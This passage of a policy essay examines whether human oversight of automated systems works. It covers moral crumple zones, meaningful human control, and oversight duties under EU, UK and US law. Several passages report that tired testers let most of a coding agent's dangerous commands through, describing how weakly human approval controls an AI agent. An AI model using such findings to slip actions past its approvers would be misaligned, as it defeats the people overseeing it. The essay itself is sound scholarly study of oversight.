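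These replies narrow the gap but do not close it. A commander who uses an unreliable weapon may be reckless, but that is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners. Sometimes everyone has taken reasonable care. Matthias gives the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. When people are hurt, an organisation can still owe them an explanation, compensation and a safer design, even if no individual deserves punishment.

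### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people blame someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room did not directly display the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Nothing there showed that a maintenance worker had left a valve closed two days earlier, either. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged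 and started the accident. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish argues that safety rules can have the same effect. Under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

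Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Because of a software error, the display showed that the machine had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the story came out. Her few cases show that blame can fall unfairly on operators, but not how often it does.

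### The Tempe prosecution

Elish wrote her article before prosecutors decided whether to charge the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter, but recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night. Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

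The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. They also argued that without a second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts.

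Vasquez had a working brake and steering wheel, and federal investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to use them. In that respect, she does not fit Elish's description of someone with little control. But her control depended on staying attentive, which is hard when almost nothing happens. If her mind had merely wandered after hours of uneventful driving, she would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Looking at a phone for much of the trip is easier to avoid than a wandering mind, although Uber would share responsibility for the distraction if she was reading work messages.

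The concept better explains why prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber's decisions about braking, alerts and staffing had also made the crash more likely. The chairman of the NTSB called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to the trade publication ISHN. The board still gave the operator's distraction, not the company's failings, as the probable cause. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, describes this as "highly surprising" because the board accepted that people who monitor automation become less vigilant. The public may read "probable cause" as a judgement about who was most to blame.

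Naming an overseer can also protect an organisation before anything goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and governments use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people without explaining what the human does. Their paper does not measure how common this is, but it raises a good question about any such system: does the person's intervention have any meaningful effect?

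### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control is meant to answer that question. It came out of political debates about autonomous weapons around 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and would behave differently if those reasons were different. Good results are not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. It did well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon may have harmed no civilians only because none came near it.

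Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

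Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. For example, a driverless car that reliably obeys traffic law can track society's reasons without consulting its passenger. The conditions also do not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander may knowingly use a weapon for an unlawful attack. They do not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them, so people who accept the definition can still disagree about a particular system.

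Suppose an employee approves 400 of an AI agent's prompts in an eight-hour day, one every 72 seconds. If the employee is like Anthropic's tired testers, they miss nearly all the dangerous commands, so their approval hardly makes the agent more responsive to anyone's reasons. Anthropic's automatic check improves tracking far more, although no person is involved at that moment.

Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what each person knows and what responsibility they accept. The employee may expect to take the blame but not understand the commands. The manager who set the pace may believe that the employee reads every command. The agent's supplier may know that people rarely read them all, but regard the customer as responsible. In that case, nobody meets the condition, even though the company has a record of 400 human approvals.

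A developer may know that they barely read the approval prompts and therefore limit the agent to files they can restore. This developer understands the risk and can answer for it because of the limits they set, not because they clicked "approve".

Van den Hoven adds that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do their duty, and that its designers must make this check possible. Boeing failed to do so for the first 737 MAX pilots when it left MCAS out of their manual.

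### Does it matter that a person decides?

Human oversight can be a means of preventing harm or of making sure that someone is responsible. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, reports that many legal scholars also consider human involvement essential in itself, though they rarely explain why at length. They tend to link it to democratic legitimacy, the idea that people should be able to understand and take part in the procedures that govern them. Koulu thinks that European policy relies too heavily on human control, given the evidence of how poorly people exercise it.

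One possible explanation is that a person can answer for a decision, whereas software can generate reasons for it but cannot take responsibility. Sparrow argues that people owe this accountability even to their enemies, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Similarly, when a judge refuses to release a defendant, the defendant can ask for reasons from someone who can reconsider the decision and regret a mistake.

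Existing practice often falls short of this ideal. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that autonomous weapons are no less respectful than weapons that people already accept. An artillery crew, for example, may never see the people it kills. An official who signs a hundred refusals a day does not give each applicant a considered judgement either. The value of a human decision therefore depends on whether somebody has thought about the case. It may be cheaper to provide this by letting the machine decide first and giving everyone the right to have a person reconsider the result.

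Delacroix (2018), in *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?*, gives another reason, based on what professionals owe their clients. She is responding to Richard and Daniel Susskind, who argue that most people cannot afford good professional help and that machines could provide it. They hold that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome", and they would accept some loss of moral character in professional work in return.

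Delacroix replies that people often need a professional when they are losing their sense of who they are, for example when facing a murder charge, a divorce or a serious illness. A lawyer who treats such a client as a case or a child can make that loss worse, even if the legal advice is correct. She thinks such treatment threatens the principle that everyone has equal moral worth. She therefore favours systems that help lawyers meet their responsibility to such clients over systems that replace lawyers.

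Delacroix's argument is persuasive for conversations with a frightened client, but less so for routine paperwork. She also admits that professionals often fall short of this ideal. Without a machine, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may get no help at all, which does not protect their equal worth either.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people develop moral judgement through practice, so those who delegate hard choices may become worse at making them. This would matter because their later decisions could suffer and because good judgement is part of being a good person. The evidence on other skills makes her concern plausible, especially for beginners, but the experiments on pilots, doctors and programmers did not measure moral judgement. Practice can also harm other people, and a defendant should not have to spend a month in jail needlessly so that a judge can develop better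 judgement.

### The cost of insisting on a person

The main argument against requiring a human decision is that, if a machine does less harm, some people will suffer harm they would otherwise have avoided. In the study of bail judges, overriding the algorithm led to about 24 more missed court dates or new arrests for every 1,000 defendants released. Some of those arrests were presumably for crimes with victims. The victims the algorithm would have spared are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them, but their injuries are as real as a defendant's interest in having a human judge.

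To justify the extra harm, those who want a person to decide must show that the person will give each case real thought, which an overseer who approves almost everything does not do. They must also show that an appeal to a human being would not provide most of the same benefit, and be able to defend the harm to the people who suffer it.

People who want the machine to decide must show that it does less harm than the best available combination of people and machines, in the conditions where it will be used. They have to count harms that are hard to measure, such as humiliating a client or detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. They also need to name a person who understands the system, has the power to change or withdraw it, and will answer to the people it harms.

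The case for letting a machine drive is already strong in ordinary city traffic. Passengers and pedestrians mainly want to arrive unhurt, and a driver does not pass judgement on them. Bail decisions are harder to automate, because defendants may lose their freedom over a judgement about what kind of person they are. A lower arrest rate is a good reason to use the algorithm, but it does not replace a hearing before someone who can change the decision.

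## What does the law require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act is probably the most detailed general law on human oversight. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring credit. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it and might be a hospital or an employer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles cover risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after those measures.

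### What the overseer must be able to do

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for faults and unexpected results.
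2. Remaining aware of automation bias.
3. Interpreting the output correctly.
4. Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output.
5. Intervening in its operation, or bringing it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The deployer then has to choose suitable people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together the two articles cover most of what a person needs in order to intervene:

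| What a person needs | Where the Act requires it |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Article 14, first three abilities |
| Skill | Article 26, competence and training |
| Authority | Article 26, and the fourth ability in Article 14 |
| Technical means | Article 14, last two abilities |
| Time | Not named |

Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case, so a deployer could give a trained official full authority and thirty seconds per case, and argue that it had met both. A regulator could reply that "effective" oversight and "necessary support" imply enough time, but neither phrase gives a deployer a number to plan with, whereas the rule for Level 3 cars specifies ten seconds. Some companies prepare even less. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

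Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, which keeps their opinions independent. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where two checks are deemed disproportionate, even though a wrong match can do some of its worst damage in those areas.

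The Act also leaves out much of the technology that oversight researchers have studied. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, which are due to include similar requirements later. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 14 does not govern its approval prompts. A company that sold the same agent for ranking job applicants would have to comply with Article 14.

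### When the duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time.

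A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no final deadline. Frequent updates may bring many AI systems under the Act sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change.

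Until then, a weaker duty on training applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support such knowledge, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter wording on competence and training will therefore matter more for overseers once it takes effect.

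### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the second item on the list is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not find out from the Act's drafting history why lawmakers chose only automation bias. The Act does not mention, for instance, that people can also trust an algorithm too little.

Their main criticism is that the Act requires awareness of automation bias but does not adequately address its causes, which include screen design, task difficulty, workload, tiredness, training and whether anyone holds the overseer to account. Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness on the provider alone. The provider controls the design and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. A provider may therefore treat a paragraph about automation bias in the manual as sufficient, while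 the deployer gives each overseer too many cases to read.

Experiments support this criticism. Wrong computer advice misled even students who knew it could be wrong and doctors trained to evaluate it, so a warning alone is a weak remedy.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could enforce the duty. A single bad decision is weak evidence of bias, because anyone can make a mistake. To show bias, an authority would need many decisions and some way of knowing what the right ones were. In their example, a hiring system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. An overseer sees that the system has selected 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%. But if there were ten applicants of each sex, the system selected three women and four men, and the overseer may reasonably see nothing unfair. An authority that can't establish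 what the overseer should have done can't show that automation bias caused a wrong decision.

They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the timestamps on decisions. An official who approved 200 refusals at six seconds each would be hard to defend. They also propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and require both providers and deployers to follow it. This is more practical than amending the Act, but a general reference to research would leave companies unsure what to do. A standard that required them to measure how many errors their overseers catch, for example by planting errors, would be clearer.

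Another gap is that a provider can exempt a system from high-risk status, even if its intended use is listed as high-risk, by judging that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Automation bias, however, can turn a system meant only to support a decision into one that makes it. The provider must document its assessment, but no authority reviews it before the system goes on sale.

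### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

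Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rule easily by having an employee click "accept". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made one version of this harder. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed the facts behind her score. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

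The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The judges also saw that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

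Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because the court looked at what determines the outcome rather than who formally decides. This test is better than asking whether a person was present, but it is imperfect, because staff who nearly always follow a score may be accepting it blindly or agreeing because it is right. A bank could also make its staff look more independent by having them overrule some scores at random, which would make its decisions worse.

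The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the member states appears to drop the change. When the business group EACCNY reviewed the plans, the European Parliament had not settled its position and the existing rule was still in force.

Britain inherited Article 22 but has replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), whose provisions on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, but they must tell those people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move "from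 a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

A right to challenge decisions could make better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a lender's software refuses 400 people, 40 of them wrongly. Checking every refusal for five minutes takes about 33 hours. If half of those wrongly refused and a tenth of the others complain, a reviewer sees 56 cases, of which 20 contain an error. Spending half an hour on each takes 28 hours. Errors make up a larger share of these cases, and the complaints may include facts the software lacked. But the 20 wrongly refused people who did not complain get no review, and they may be the ones with the least time, confidence or knowledge of their rights.

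These safeguards apply only if the decision lacks "meaningful human involvement", which British law does not fully define. Organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is new draft guidance, and a statutory code of practice is to follow.

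The same British law sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count if an official could have stepped in but never looked at it.

### Three kinds of human involvement

"Meaningful involvement" is hard to define partly because people can take part in a decision in very different ways. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these ways using the oracle machine from theoretical computer science, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the option of stopping the machine does not count.

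Their three kinds differ in the number of real questions, as in their example of planning a car journey:

| Kind | Real questions | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only let the machine go on or stop it | Offers one route to accept or reject |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | Offers several routes to choose from |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | Works out times, stops and priorities with the driver |

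Chiodo and colleagues argue that European and British law treats different kinds of human oversight too much alike. A stop button and a long exchange with the machine can both qualify, although they give a person very different influence. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, like the long exchange, where safety matters, because it draws most on human judgement.

They also find what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. Suppose a loan officer picks one of three options from a program. The officer clearly made the choice, but may not know how the program calculated the options. If the officer instead answers twenty questions from the program along the way, each question reveals something about what the program is doing, though the calculations between questions remain hidden. A bad decision may then result from a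 combination of answers and calculations, which makes it harder to say who caused it.

The trade-off seems real where responsibility depends on who caused what. It may be avoidable in law, because legislators can decide in advance who will be responsible for the result, however complicated its causes. The classification also describes how much influence a design allows people rather than how much they use. A coding agent that changes course whenever a user refuses a command counts as involved interaction, but Anthropic's tired testers let about 95% of the dangerous commands through.

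### Relieving the person of responsibility

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is not criminally liable for how it drives. A government-authorised company is responsible for the driving instead. The user must still be fit to drive and must respond when the car signals them to take over. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

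The Act does not require a person to watch a reliable machine for hours, which people do badly. It also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car as self-driving, so a company may not advertise a car as driving itself and then blame the driver for not watching. A driver whose car needs supervision remains responsible, as the operator was in Tempe.

The approach is weakest at the takeover, because the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, and by then the user may be holding the wheel without yet understanding the traffic. The approach also depends on being able to test the machine against a clear standard. The Act's safety principles must require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lawmakers would find it much harder to write such a standard for asylum decisions, where people disagree about what a good decision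 is.

### Military decisions

The US Department of Defense also does not require a person to approve every action. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" by a fixed rule. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, and they must pass realistic tests. Much of the human judgement therefore comes well before any attack. The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress.

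After the presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Even a written promise that humans will be "involved" would allow an officer to approve a target every few seconds.

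### Should the law demand proof?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because officials and suppliers can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter making a similar complaint, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

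The false reassurance could be large. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly refuses 5% of claims. It assumes its staff will catch nine in ten of these errors, so it expects 0.5% of claims to end in a wrongful refusal. If staff catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 4.3% of claims will end that way. The agency might not have bought the software if it had known this.

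Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would deal with the problem Laux and Ruschemeier found in the AI Act, since authorities would judge measured results instead of an overseer's state of mind.

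A small town may be unable to afford the tests this proposal requires, because good ones need the agency's own staff, realistic cases and enough errors to measure how well staff catch them. A strict rule could also block software that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, just because nobody has shown that checking it helps. The evidence should therefore compare current practice with the whole arrangement, including both the software and the human checks. Green's charge that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is strongest where an agency would otherwise have refused the software, because if it would have bought the software anyway, even a weak check prevents some harm.

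There are also good reasons to keep oversight duties while the evidence is weak. An overseer who misses most individual errors may still notice, after a run of complaints, that the whole system has gone wrong. Someone must then have the authority to switch it off and a way to do so, which engineers have to build beforehand. The AI Act supports this kind of oversight by requiring deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and to suspend the system and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

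The duties also give overseers a basis for demanding training and authority from their employers. Few companies would pay for training or let staff overrule a profitable system merely because researchers recommend it. Many experiments had poor results partly because the overseers lacked such support, so those results are as much a reason to enforce Article 26 as to doubt Article 14.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest another justification, that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that machines do not take over the power to decide. A democracy can legitimately make that choice, but it only makes sense if the person really decides, rather than adding a signature that has no effect on the outcome.

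These arguments support stop buttons, logs, trained staff and a right to human review much better than they support a rule that someone must approve every case. If an organisation can show that such approvals catch almost nothing, the law could let it replace them with a measure that has done better in tests. British law on self-driving cars makes a similar change by replacing the watching driver with a company that is legally responsible for the car.
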